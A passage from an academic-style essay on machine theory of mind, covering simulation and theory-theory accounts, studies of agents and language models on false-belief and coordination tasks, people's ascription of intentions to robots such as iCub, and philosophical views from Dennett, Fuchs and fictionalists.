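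In a second game, two agents competed for the ingredients of different recipes. The simulating agent won about 75 to 80 percent of the time against each of the others, but it lost by a large margin to an agent that had been given its opponent's recipe. In a third game, one agent had to stand on a switch to open a door for the other. The simulating agents still did best on average, but their lead was smaller. An agent could interpret its partner only after learning both roles itself. Across the three games, the agents settled on the right goal in roughly 60 to 80 percent of episodes.

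These agents are among the clearest cases of simulation in a machine because they use the same network, with the same weights, for themselves and for others. They also simulate under the most favorable conditions, since all of them have the same design and learned the same games, which makes each a good model of its partner. Raileanu and colleagues leave partners that differ from the agent itself for later work. A partner that always walked around the edge of the grid before collecting anything would probably mislead these agents.

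The comparison also does not show how much the reuse contributed. None of the rival agents explicitly estimated its partner's goal, so the advantage may have come from having such an estimate. A fairer comparison would include an agent that infers goals with a second network trained only on other agents' behavior, which is closer to what a theory theorist would build.

### Finding the agent in the first place

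Raileanu's agents know which object on the grid is their partner. In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (August 2026) propose a framework that tries to do without this information. A machine watching the world has to decide which events are actions. It has to tell, for example, that an apple did not *want* to fall off the table. The framework counts something as an agent if the machine can predict what it does by assuming that it works somewhat like the machine itself.

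They trained one agent to collect food on a grid and another to reach the lower-left edge. A third system started with a copy of the food collector's networks and watched the edge-seeker, alongside a decoy that wandered at random. It received no information about which was which or what either was doing. At each step, it predicted the next state of the world on the assumption that an agent was choosing among the possible actions:

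P(next state) = Σ P(action) × P(next state | action)

The sum is over all actions. The probability of each action depends on how much the supposed agent values its result, and the system learns these values by observing the agent's behavior. The system is penalized for moving too far from the food collector's networks and for spreading probability over many actions. The decoy is a poor fit because it moves at random, and no set of values makes random moves predictable. The edge-seeker becomes predictable once the system assigns a high value to being at the edge.

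To test what the system had learned, Kuhn and colleagues had it play the edge game itself. After 35 episodes, averaged over five runs, it did far better than a random walk and nearly as well as the agent it had watched. They describe this as an early result in a small world where everything is visible. They have not tested how performance falls as the two agents become less alike.

The system starts with a copy of the food collector's networks and changes it to fit its observations, so it ends up with a separate model of the other agent and reuses less than its name suggests. A simulation theorist could call this simulation followed by adjustment. But the experiment doesn't show that the starting point mattered, because Kuhn and colleagues compared the system only with the random walk and the trained agent. If an otherwise identical system that started from random weights did as well, there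 would be no reason to credit the result to empathy.

### What language models can do

No one designed language models to simulate people, but researchers have tested them on the tasks that psychologists use to study how children understand minds. In the best-known task, which resembles the story of the hidden treasure, Sally puts a ball in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is out. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the debate began when Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that models such as GPT-3.5 passed classic tests of this kind without being trained for them. Tomer Ullman soon showed that small changes to the stories could make GPT-3.5 fail. In 2024, Melanie Sclar and colleagues wrote a program that searches for especially difficult stories, and GPT-4o scored only slightly above chance on them.

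Newer models do much better. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested several that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. The models made almost no mistakes on Sally-Anne stories or on stories about lies, jokes and misunderstandings. De Haan and colleagues also wrote new stories on Ullman's principles, so that the models could not have seen them in training, and the models solved most of those.

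One story was an exception, and all the models scored zero on it. Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Asked where Adu will look when he returns, Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and answered that he would look on the chest. But the flower had been on the chest, not inside it, so Adu could see from the door that it was gone. De Haan and colleagues think that the change is obvious only to somebody who can picture the room. Claude's answer also suggests that it recognized the type of story and gave the usual solution, without simulating Adu or applying a theory to him.

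A model that passes such tests may also fail to use the answer when predicting what someone will do. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) uses a story in which Mary picks up a can of Pringles with moldy chips in it and walks to the cashier. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, recognized what characters like Mary did not know 99.4 percent of the time. But when it had to choose which of two things the character would do next, such as paying for the chips or reporting the mold, it was right only 28.9 percent of the time. Random guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time, so the model wasn't guessing. It seems to have mostly chosen what someone who knew about the mold would do. Reminding it of the character's state of mind raised the score to 63.2 percent.

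In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) replaced stories with a game. Two players see the same four words and must choose the same one without communicating. Suppose one is a baker, the other is a sailor, and the words are "oven," "anchor," "biscuit" and "house." If each knows the other's profession, they should choose "biscuit," which suits both. If only the baker knows, and both are aware of this, they should choose "anchor," because the sailor has no reason to think of ovens. If neither knows, they should choose "house," which has nothing to do with either profession.

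Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always agreed on the expected word in the first two situations. When only one player knew the other's profession, most of the fourteen models agreed on it in about 20 to 30 percent of games, compared with about 6 percent for two players choosing at random. When neither player knew, even Gemini had trouble unless it was prompted to consider what the other player knew. Most failures in this situation happened because a player chose the word that suited its own profession.

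Gemini's lead may be partly due to the same model having written the scenarios, which could have made their associations easier for it to follow. Each model apparently played with a copy of itself, so its own process was as similar to its partner's as possible. To simulate the partner, it only had to work out what it would choose if it had the partner's information. The weaker models' egocentric choices suggest that they either did not do this or failed to keep their own information out of the simulation.

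### Taking a perspective first

Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, tried to prevent such failures by drawing on simulation theory. Their method, SimToM, uses two separate prompts. The model first picks out the events in a story that a certain character knows about, then answers the question about that character from a prompt containing only those events. In one of their examples, a woman fills a cup with whole milk, and a man replaces it with oat milk while she isn't looking. The second prompt leaves out the oat milk, so the model can answer correctly just by reporting what is in the cup.

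Saxena and colleagues later tried SimToM on three newer but fairly small models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with a plain question and with SimToM. ToMi and BigToM use stories like Sally and Anne's, and their figures cover only questions about false beliefs. OpenToM has longer stories, and Hi-ToM asks what one character thinks another thinks.

| Study | Model | Test | Plain question | SimToM |
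|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilf and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | ToMi | 67.3 | 81.0 |
| Wilf and colleagues | GPT-4 | ToMi | 25.5 | 87.8 |
| Wilf and colleagues | GPT-4 | BigToM | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| Saxena and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | OpenToM | 42.5 | 48.1 |
| Saxena and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | OpenToM | 40.5 | 45.6 |
| Saxena and colleagues | GPT-oss-20B | OpenToM | 35.6 | 34.4 |
| Saxena and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Hi-ToM | 41.4 | 41.8 |
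| Saxena and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | Hi-ToM | 40.7 | 38.8 |
| Saxena and colleagues | GPT-oss-20B | Hi-ToM | 32.6 | 31.7 |

GPT-4's improvement on ToMi is very large, though asking it to reason step by step had already raised its score to 74.3. The later gains are small or absent. A single filter may be too simple for Hi-ToM, where the model must track one perspective inside another.

When Wilf and colleagues combined the two steps in one prompt, GPT-3.5 improved much less. The oat milk apparently still affected the model's answers because the full story remained in the prompt. When people did the filtering by hand, current models came close to solving the tests.

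SimToM follows the steps that simulation theorists describe, but this doesn't show that the models simulate the characters. In the first step, the model has to identify who knows what, and it could do this with a general rule, for example that people who are out of the room don't see what happens there. In the second step, the model treats the character's version of events as the truth, which resembles Gordon's "as if" facts. But it is answering a question about a short text, and it may do so without using anything that guides its own choices. The experiment shows that hiding information from a model can improve its answers, which both theories can explain.

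Some newer models separate perspectives without a special prompt. De Haan and colleagues found that Claude distinguished what Hannah said about Ama from what Ama believed. They attribute the progress of reasoning models to finding the right solution more reliably, and think a fundamentally new way of reasoning about minds is a less likely explanation.

### Simulation, theory or neither?

A language model uses the same network to make its own decisions and to make predictions about Sally. This does not show that it simulates her, because it uses that network for everything it writes, including predictions about the weather. It is more useful to compare narrower processes within the network. For example, a language-model agent that chooses trains for a company's employees simulates a traveler if the parts of the network that determine its own choice of train also determine its prediction of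 the traveler's choice.

Studies of emotion hint that models can do without this kind of reuse. *Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) tested how well models understand other people's feelings and gave them a questionnaire about sharing those feelings. GPT-4o scored 80 percent on working out what people would feel in a situation, compared with 71 percent for psychology students. On the questionnaire, it scored 14 and the students about 44. It also correctly identified disgust from pictures of eyes 88 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for another group of students. The Huntington's cases suggest that people recognize disgust in faces partly by feeling it, so if GPT-4o feels no disgust, it must recognize it in some other way.

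However, the test seems to contain only eight pictures for each emotion, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got just one in eight right for disgust. The questionnaire is even weaker evidence, because a model's answers about its feelings depend on how its developers trained it to talk about itself. A low score may show only that they discouraged it from claiming to have feelings.

Evidence from inside a model could be more decisive. Researchers might find the parts of the network that affect the agent's own choice of train and disable them. If its predictions about travelers got worse in the same way as its own choices, that would support simulation, much as the Huntington's cases do for people. If the predictions stayed as good as before, the model must have another way of making them. To show that this other way was a theory, researchers would have to meet Martin Davies's standard for tacit knowledge. For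 instance, they would need to find a separate element corresponding to the principle that people don't know what they haven't seen, and show that changing it altered the answers about Sally, Mary and Adu alike.

A simpler test would be to retrain the agent to prefer slow trains for itself and see whether it began to expect travelers to prefer them too. Since training can have side effects throughout a network, researchers would also have to check that unrelated predictions had not changed. Kuhn and colleagues mention a related method that trains models to represent themselves and others more similarly. They point out that the method depends on correctly identifying both representations inside the network. If it worked, it would show that engineers can create this overlap, but not that ordinary models already have it.

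Until somebody carries out such tests, it is reasonable to think that language models predict people partly by recognizing familiar patterns, but we don't know how much they also use simulation or theory. Cuzzolin reports that most researchers are skeptical of the models' theory of mind, though many of the studies he cites tested older models.

### Is the machine enough like the person?

Reuse helps only if the simulator resembles the target. *Virtually Impossible*, a paper by Kugele, Neemeh, Gallagher and colleagues, argues that machines and people are still much too different. The paper criticizes a research method in which psychologists experiment on computer-generated humans to learn about real ones, but a machine that uses itself as a model of a person relies on the same resemblance.

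On one account, a virtual human must resemble a real one in five ways. It must select its actions by similar mechanisms, live in a similar environment with similar bodily experiences, and have a similar evolutionary and personal history. It must also have a similar social and cultural setting, and similar institutions. A judge, for example, relies on statutes, precedents and the other people in the courtroom, as well as her own brain, to reach a verdict.

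Kugele and colleagues use an old pocket watch to explain why similar behavior is not enough. After watching its hands for a few hours, somebody could write a program that draws a watch with hands moving at exactly the same rates. The copy would be perfect until conditions changed. It wouldn't slow down through friction or fail near a strong magnet, and it would still be running several days later, when the real watch had stopped because nobody had wound it. Even animal models can mislead, although animals share far more with us than software does. Kugele and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 8 percent of promising cancer treatments developed in animals led to successful treatments for people.

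By this standard, none of the machines described here is much like a human being. Raileanu's agents resemble each other, but only because they are all the same kind of program. Demiris's robots share some of the geometry of a human arm, and Leonardo shares a person's line of sight. A language model's output resembles people's words because it learned from them, but, as with the watch, we can conclude little from that resemblance about the process behind it.

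But Kugele and colleagues may ask for more than simulation needs. A scientist who studies virtual humans wants to discover new things about people, while a host just wants to know whether to pour. A simulation only has to match its target in the respects that matter for its purpose, as an airplane in a wind tunnel needs the right shape but no engine. On Heal's account, a machine that can think competently about timetables can work out which train the guest will choose, however different its hardware. It would go wrong if his decision depended on something other than reasons.

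Cuzzolin proposes that a machine without evidence about someone should first simulate that person using its own reasoning, then keep correcting the simulation from experience. He bases this on children, who seem to apply their own reasoning to the people around them. But a child's body and needs are much like her parents', so her first guesses are often good. A robot that has never been thirsty or sleepy would do better to start with what people have told it about thirst and sleep, and use simulation for questions such as whether a guest can see a teapot from his chair.

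## When do people ascribe intentions to machines?

Suppose a tea robot holds out the pot to a guest who has just turned his cup over to show he is finished. "It thinks I want more," he tells the host. He has ascribed a belief to the robot, but he may not think it really has beliefs. He may have imagined himself in its place, applied what he knows about such machines, or just used a familiar phrase.

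Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, separate four questions that are easy to confuse:

- Reality: does the robot have mental states?
- Belief: do people think that it has them?
- Attribution: which mental states do people ascribe to it?
- Usefulness: does ascribing mental states help people predict what the robot will do?

People can use mental states to explain or predict something's behavior without believing that it has a mind. People who watch Donald Duck chase two chipmunks for stealing his popcorn know that a drawing can't be angry, but they still explain the chase by his anger. Similarly, the guest could deny that the robot has a mind and still predict, from what it "thinks", that it will move on once he shakes his head.

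A 2012 brain-scanning study by Thierry Chaminade and colleagues shows how researchers can confuse these questions. Participants played rock-paper-scissors against a person, a humanoid robot that supposedly had a strategy for winning, and a random number generator. Two brain areas associated with thinking about other minds responded only to the person. Chaminade and colleagues concluded that participants had not adopted the intentional stance toward the robot. Thellman and Ziemke object that the experiment varied what participants believed about their opponents, which is different from whether they adopted the intentional stance. A player may believe the robot is mindless and still reason, "It expects me to play rock again, so it will play paper."

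Asking people directly whether a robot has mental states doesn't settle whether they ascribe such states to it, because they may take the question to be about what is real. Some people describe a robot's behavior in mental terms and then deny that it has a mind when asked. Answers also depend on the wording of the options. When Brian Fiala and colleagues let people choose between saying that a robot "knew" where a box was and that it "identified" the location, people preferred "identified".

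### A questionnaire about iCub

*Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, 2019) introduced a questionnaire that many later studies have used. It has 34 scenarios, each with three photographs of the humanoid robot iCub. In one, iCub is playing cards and leans forward while its opponent looks away. Respondents move a slider between two explanations, that iCub was trying to cheat and that it was unbalanced for a moment. Scores range from 0, if they fully accept the mechanical explanation, to 100, if they fully accept the mental one.

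The average score among 106 Italian speakers was 40.73, somewhat on the mechanical side. Averages for individual scenarios ranged from about 10 to 78. Of the 89 respondents unfamiliar with robots, 62 leaned toward mechanical explanations overall and 27 toward mental ones. Their answers also tended to lie near the ends of the scale, which suggests that they were choosing one explanation over the other.

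These results support the modest conclusion that people sometimes explain a robot's behavior in terms of mental states, but two of the statistical tests add little support. Marchesi and colleagues showed that the average score differed from 0, but it would have been 0 only if everyone had moved every slider all the way to the mechanical end. They also showed that the two groups' averages differed from 50, but they had formed the groups by separating people who scored above 50 from those who scored below it.

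They also looked for scenarios that drew similar answers, and found no sign that these had the same number of people in the photographs. But this analysis doesn't compare how high the scores were. The published averages come to about 54 for the eleven scenarios with one person and 35 for the twenty-one with nobody. Perhaps respondents more readily suspect iCub of cheating when someone else is in the photograph. The evidence for this is weak, though, because the only two scenarios with two people average about 29, and the scenarios differ in many other ways.

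We can't tell from the questionnaire whether people treat iCub differently from a human. People don't normally explain each other's movements by the calibration of motors, and when Marchesi and colleagues tried a version with a human in the photographs, respondents found the task very strange and thought the person seemed robotic.

In *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, Datteri (2026) doubts that the two kinds of explanation are opposites. In one scenario, a girl points at a ball and iCub gives it to her. Respondents can say that iCub understood that she wanted the ball or that it tracked her hand movements. But to track a hand, iCub may need an internal state that represents where the hand is, so someone who chooses this answer may also be ascribing a kind of mental state. Conversely, someone who says that iCub was trying to cheat may think that a mechanism makes it do so.

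Schellen and Wykowska (2019), in *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, point out another limitation: respondents judge photographs of a single type of robot. They might react differently to a robot in the same room.

### What people mean when they ascribe a belief

When the guest says that the robot thinks he wants more tea, he may mean it literally. He may be using "thinks" as shorthand for a state of the robot's software, such as having classified his cup as empty. He may be playing along with the host's children, who pretend that the robot is a butler. Or he may have no opinion about the robot's mind and find that talking this way helps him predict what it will do.

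Datteri has argued that to ascribe a belief to something is to believe that it has one, so someone who says that the robot believes something ascribes a belief to it only if they mean this literally. If so, the belief and attribution questions cannot be separated as Thellman and Ziemke propose. On this view, someone watching the cartoon would believe only that Donald is angry in the story.

This dispute is partly about the word "ascribe", but the differences in meaning may affect what people expect. A guest talking about the software might expect a sticker on the cup to confuse the robot, while one who literally means that the robot has intentions might expect it to be embarrassed by its mistake. Both could use the same words and choose the same rating on the slider.

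### Watching videos with a robot

*Belief in sharing the same phenomenological experience* (Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2021; published in a journal in 2022) reports three experiments in which participants watched videos beside the robot iCub, which reacted to the videos either as a person might or in a machine-like way. People were more inclined to explain iCub's behavior by mental states after spending time with the human-like version, but not after spending time with the machine-like one.

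The experiments bear on the argument about the lifeworld because they varied whether iCub appeared to share an experience with the participants. The researchers changed how iCub behaved, but they didn't give it the ability to enjoy a film. The participants' answers are therefore evidence about what prompts people to ascribe intentions, and would be the same whether or not iCub experienced anything. Fuchs could accept the result, since he already worries that lifelike machines will mislead people.

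We also can't be sure that the appearance of sharing caused the change. Marchesi and colleagues say only that the human-like robot "presumably" gave people the impression that it was like them. Its behavior may instead have been easier to describe in mental terms. To test this, researchers could make iCub react just as expressively but at the wrong moments, as if it were watching a different film. If people still became more willing to ascribe mental states to it, they would not be responding to a shared experience.

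In another experiment, Abdulaziz Abubshait and colleagues gave all participants the same color-sorting task with iCub, but told some that they were collaborating with it and others that they were working for themselves. Those who believed they were collaborating were more likely to adopt the intentional stance afterward. *Task sharing with the humanoid robot iCub* (2022) reports a similar effect of sharing a task. So people may ascribe intentions to a robot partly because of how they see their relationship to it. *Factors influencing the adoption of the intentional stance*, a chapter on this research, argues that a social bond can make the robot seem "like me" whether or not the person and the robot have a common goal.

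### Attention and joint action

Some experiments use measures that depend less on what people say. In 2012, Eva Wiese and colleagues asked participants to distinguish stimuli that appeared to the left or right of a robot's face. The direction of the robot's gaze affected participants more when they thought a human was controlling the robot. In *Adopting the Intentional Stance Affects Social Attention* (2025), Marchesi, Kompatsiari and colleagues also connect the stance with how people attend to a humanoid robot.

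Datteri objects that telling participants who controls a robot doesn't establish what they ascribe to it. If a participant thinks someone is moving the robot's eyes by remote control, she may be following that person's gaze. She would then be ascribing an intention to the person, and the robot would only be the means of expressing it.

When two people carry a table upstairs, each may feel some control over what the other does. Psychologists call this the sense of joint agency. Navare, Ciardo and colleagues found in *When performing actions with robots* (*Science Robotics*, 2024) that ascribing intentions to a robot affected whether people felt joint agency with it. They recorded the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, using EEG. When they presented the robot as an intentional agent, participants' brains seemed to predict the sensory results of its actions about as accurately as the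 results of their own.

People can also feel less responsible for an action when someone else could have acted. In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency* (Ciardo, 2020), participants rated how much control they felt over the outcomes of their own actions. A robot partner reduced this feeling about as much as a human partner did, while a mechanical air pump did not have the same effect. So people seem to respond to a robot as a possible agent. This is a practical problem if, say, a nurse feels less in control of what she does because a robot is helping her.

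Roselli, Ciardo and Wykowska (2022), in *Intentions with actions*, studied whether people feel a vicarious sense of agency over a robot's actions. They inferred this from timing, because people tend to perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time when they feel in control. When participants judged when the effect occurred, they showed vicarious agency only if the robot had acted physically rather than digitally. But those who ascribed more intentionality to the robot tended to show more vicarious agency in both conditions. Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues (2022), in *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency*, also found that a robot's human-likeness made a difference. To feel vicarious agency, a person may therefore need to be able to relate the robot's action to one of her own, as well as ascribe intentions to it.

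### Do people expect robots to be rational?

Knowing what a robot believes and wants isn't enough to predict what it will do. Datteri gives the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner whose battery light comes on. Its owner may think that it wants to recharge and that it believes the docking station is in the kitchen. She can expect it to go there only if she also assumes something about how its beliefs and desires affect its behavior.

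According to Dennett, someone who takes the intentional stance assumes that the system will act rationally. But the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner could rely on a simpler rule, that whenever it wants to recharge, it turns toward the room where it believes the charging station is. She doesn't have to think of this rule as rational. She could even ascribe beliefs and desires to the machine while expecting it to act foolishly.

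These assumptions can lead to different predictions. Suppose a chair blocks the usual way to the kitchen, but the vacuum cleaner can take a longer way around. An owner who assumes it is rational will expect it to take the detour, while one who relies on the simple rule may expect it to keep bumping into the chair. Both owners have ascribed the same belief and desire to it. Similarly, a pedestrian may think a self-driving car wants to avoid hurting her but still not trust it to stop.

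Datteri concludes that the iCub questionnaire measures only half of the intentional stance, since a respondent can say that iCub was trying to cheat without expecting it to cheat rationally. He also argues that people can assume rationality without ascribing mental states. An engineer may predict a thermostat's behavior by assuming that it is well adapted to the goal of keeping a room warm, without thinking that it wants warmth.

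He suggests adapting a 1995 experiment by György Gergely and colleagues on twelve-month-old infants. One group repeatedly watched a ball take a curved path around an obstacle to reach a certain place. The researchers then removed the obstacle. These infants were more surprised when the ball took the same curved path than when it went straight, although they had never seen it go straight. To check that the curved path was not surprising in itself, the researchers also tested a control group that had seen the ball take it with nothing in the way. The infants who had seen the detour apparently expected the ball to take the most direct route available.

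A version for adults could use a tea robot that goes around a chair to reach a guest. After somebody moves the chair out of the way, participants would predict the robot's next route. If they expected it to go straight to the guest, they would be assuming that it was rational in at least this narrow sense. If they expected the same detour again, they might think that it was repeating its movements. Researchers could compare these predictions with their questionnaire scores to see whether people who use more mental language also expect more rational behavior.

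### Machines that talk

Language models have no face or gestures, but they produce the kind of language that people normally take as evidence of a mind. A coherent or emotional reply gives the impression that someone is behind the words, even if the evidence doesn't justify it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) calls this "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see patterns such as faces in clouds. Freire and colleagues think that knowing one is talking to a computer may not be enough to prevent it.

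People had similar impressions of the early chatbot ELIZA. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think the impression soon disappears with ELIZA but persists with language models. Freire and colleagues reply that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that even a model that remained consistent might only strengthen the illusion people had with ELIZA. This is a fair warning against inferring a mind from the impression but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't show that the impression is always mistaken.

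Some of this may be due to ordinary grammar. In the sentence "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", ChatGPT appears where we would normally expect a speaker. We also say that a clock says five without thinking that the clock believes it. So people's use of such verbs is weak evidence that they ascribe mental states, particularly when there is no convenient alternative wording.

Culture may also affect which mental states people ascribe to robots. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Nicolas Spatola and colleagues of how people interpret scenes with robots. Animistic beliefs, such as the belief that objects can have spirits, were associated with ascribing thought but not emotion to robots among East Asian participants, and emotion but not thought among Western participants. A single questionnaire score could therefore hide whether people are ascribing thought or emotion.

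The evidence on language models is harder to compare with the robot experiments. The interrogators in Jones and Bergen's Turing test often mistook GPT-4.5 for a person. But an interrogator who thinks she is talking to a person will ascribe intentions to her partner, so the result doesn't show that she would ascribe them to something she knew to be a machine. To find out, researchers could tell participants that their partner was a language model and ask them to predict what it would do next. For example, they might give the model a train timetable, change a departure without giving it access to the update, and ask participants which train it would recommend. Participants could predict correctly by reasoning from the outdated timetable, whether or not they would say that the model believed it.

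### Simulation, theory or habit?

The questionnaire results don't show that people simulate robots. A respondent might say that iCub was trying to cheat because she imagined being in its place, because she has a theory about why players lean forward, or because people usually describe card games this way. The studies of attention and joint action make it less likely that ascription is only a habit of speech. The results about physical action and prediction would also fit Gordon's suggestion that people use the same resources to act and to interpret others. But the responses studied are fairly simple, and a theory theorist could say that people use their own bodies for some of them and use a theory to work out a robot's beliefs.

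In three experiments, Bardi, Desmet and Brass (2018, *Spontaneous Theory of Mind is reduced for nonhuman-like agents*) found that people spontaneously took less account, if any, of an agent's beliefs when the agent was not human-like. One such agent was a dog, and experience with dogs made no difference. This is easier to explain if people rely on similarity to themselves, since we might expect dog owners to have a better theory of dogs. However, even a dog owner's theory might not credit dogs with many beliefs, so the result doesn't rule out theory theory.

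Thellman and Ziemke recommend adapting the false-belief task to robots because it measures predictions instead of descriptions. They imagine a street with one robot that can detect things behind walls, another that cannot see through glass, and a third with roughly human senses. They suspect people would start from their own perspective and adjust it for each robot. If so, people would sometimes forget that the second robot cannot see a teapot behind a glass door, especially when in a hurry.

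Such mistakes would suggest simulation but not prove it. A theory theorist could say that people have a theory of how humans see and have to correct it for unusual robots. A better experiment would use something that influences people's choices without their knowing it, such as the position of an object in the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed.

Researchers could adapt this as follows:

1. One group chooses from a row of identical teacups, so that the researchers can check whether people favor a certain position.
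2. A second group sees the same row and predicts which cup a robot will choose.
3. A third group predicts which cup a random device will select.

Suppose people favored the cup on the right for themselves and expected the robot to favor it too, but did not expect this of the random device. This would suggest that they were using their own decision process to predict the robot's choice. A theory theorist would have to say that people's theory of robots happened to include a preference that people didn't know they had themselves. A habit of speaking about robots in mental terms would not explain why people expected the robot to take that cup.

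If the third group also favored the cup on the right, people might simply tend to name the object in that position. If only the first group favored it, the predictions would not be evidence of simulation, at least for choices of this kind. Researchers could then tell participants that the robot always chooses by the number on the bottom of the cup. Someone who simulates the robot would have to set her own preference aside, and might still slightly favor the cup on the right.

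## Is it ever correct to say that a machine intends something?

If the host tells her guest that the tea robot intends to refill his cup, she may correctly predict what it will do next, but philosophers disagree about whether it really has an intention. An intention is a commitment to act, so she implies more than that the robot's arm is about to move. For example, she would expect it to go around a chair in its way and to come back later if the pot was empty.

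### The charge of a category mistake

For Fuchs, the host is wrong however well she predicts the robot's behavior. He ties intentionality to consciousness and consciousness to life, so in his view a robot is not the kind of thing that can intend anything. He compares the robot Sophia's talk to the hollow words of a parrot.

He supports this with John Searle's 1980 thought experiment, the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a manual of rules for answering Chinese questions. Somebody outside passes questions in through a slit, and the man uses the rules to pass back suitable answers. The person outside doesn't notice anything wrong, but the man understands nothing. Searle concluded that a computer could also run its program perfectly without understanding anything. Dennett isn't persuaded, because he thinks a whole system can understand even if none of its parts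 does.

Fuchs's charge depends on his theory of intentionality, so it isn't obvious in the way that "numbers don't get thirsty" is obvious to anyone who knows what numbers are. If the guest dozes off in his armchair, he still intends to catch the six o'clock train, though he isn't conscious of intending anything. Fuchs could reasonably reply that only someone who is conscious at other times can have an intention while asleep. But this concedes that the intention itself needn't be conscious, so Fuchs has to explain why whoever has it must be conscious at other times.

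### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. In the physical stance, we rely on its materials and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long. In the design stance, we assume that a thing will work as its designers meant it to. We can then predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery, but this prediction is no longer reliable if someone has filled the clock with liquid helium.

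To take the intentional stance, the host treats the robot as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe, given its position and purpose, and then what it ought to want. She predicts that it will act on those desires in light of those beliefs. Dennett claims that anything whose behavior we can predict this way, reliably and in many situations, really is a believer.

Daniel Dennett counts a system as a believer if we can reliably predict its behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to it. This seems to include everything. A lectern, he jokes, might believe that it stands at the center of the civilized world and want to stay there, which predicts that it won't move. But we already knew that, and made up the beliefs to fit. With a chess computer, attributing beliefs and goals helps us predict what it will do. In a position with thirty legal moves, perhaps six are worth considering,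 and an opponent who expects the computer to play sensibly can ignore the other twenty-four without knowing anything about its program.

By this standard, a tea robot that pours whenever its camera detects an empty cup is at best a borderline case, because that simple rule predicts everything it does. If the robot also takes detours, fetches a new pot and asks where the kettle has gone, the rules needed to predict its behavior get longer, but the host can still say that it intends to refill the cup.

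An engineer might be able to predict all this from the robot's circuits. Dennett takes a more extreme case from Robert Nozick, in which Martians can predict everything people do from physics alone. They could calculate exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he dials to place an order. But Dennett thinks they would miss the objective fact that he could have placed the same order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. The robot could likewise reach the cup by many routes, and somebody who calculated only the current in its motors would miss what those routes have in common.

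Dennett also asks what a machine's beliefs are about. A simple thermostat could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different devices, which gives little reason to say that its states are about heat. He then imagines giving it an eye to see people shivering, an ear to hear complaints, and the ability to buy fuel. With each addition, it becomes harder to use the same mechanism for anything but heating a room. So Dennett requires a machine to have rich connections with its surroundings, but not to share a lifeworld with us.

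One can accept much of this without agreeing that intentions consist in being predictable. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats the usefulness of ascribing agency to a system as at least good evidence that it is an intentional agent. On this weaker claim, which is easier to defend, the host's successful predictions are evidence that the robot has intentions, but other evidence could count against it.

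### As if, and make-believe

A more cautious host could use Dennett's method but say only that the robot behaves *as if* it intended to refill the cup. This is enough to warn the guest to move his sleeve. *Understanding Social Robots* (Ziemke, 2023) argues that people need two skills for this: suspending disbelief, to anticipate what the robot will do, and suspending belief, to remember that its intentionality is fundamentally different from a living being's. Ziemke points out that a robotic lawnmower may work in our garden without sharing our social world.

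The as-if view deals well with some of Dennett's odder examples. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking another. Thinking this way helped the electrician protect a water pump, yet few people would conclude that lightning wants anything. Dennett can reply that we can predict very little about lightning by talking this way. But if such talk let us predict what a robot would do in thousands of unfamiliar situations, a defender of the as-if view would have to say what the robot still lacked. Fuchs would say it lacked consciousness, but a defender who doesn't share his theory would need another answer.

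Fictionalists think that people who ascribe intentions to machines are taking part in make-believe. A theatergoer can correctly say that Hamlet intends to kill the king, though she knows that the actor doesn't. In *Social robots and the intentional stance*, Veit and Browning (2023) similarly regard social robots as interactive depictions, and explain why people treat them as designed artifacts yet willingly interact with them as if they were real agents. If the host's children pretend that the robot is a butler, they can be right or wrong about whom the butler intends to serve first, depending on where the robot goes.

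This fits the children's game better than it fits the guest who moves his sleeve. The guest isn't pretending. He wants to know what a real machine will do with real tea. A fictionalist could say that he is using the game to get information, as one might use a model train to explain an accident. But then the game has to match how the robot works, and someone has to explain why it does.

In *Understanding A.I.*, Schmetkamp (2020) compares robots with fictional characters to argue that we can empathize with robots to a certain degree. She accepts that robots don't feel anything. Still, we can infer or imagine how a robot perceives and moves through its world, as we do with a film character, and she thinks that in doing so we ascribe an individual perspective to it. It doesn't matter to her whether somebody narrated, projected or programmed that perspective.

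Fuchs objects that if Anna Karenina were real, she would have experiences that our empathy could match, whereas a robot is real and has none. This is a strong objection to the idea that we can share a robot's feelings, but a weaker one to more modest perspective-taking. If the robot's camera is behind the teapot, the host can imagine the view from there and work out that the robot has missed the overturned cup. She can be right about this even if the robot doesn't experience the view.

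Schmetkamp also asks whether we *should* empathize with robots. Doing so might help us work with them, and it might keep us from becoming callous, which was Kant's reason for treating animals well. She prefers the pragmatist answer that we increasingly have to deal with robots in a shared world, and that giving them moral consideration is part of how we understand ourselves and others. None of these reasons requires a robot to have intentions, so a reader could accept them and still agree with Fuchs about what robots are.

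### Minimal agents and extended purposes

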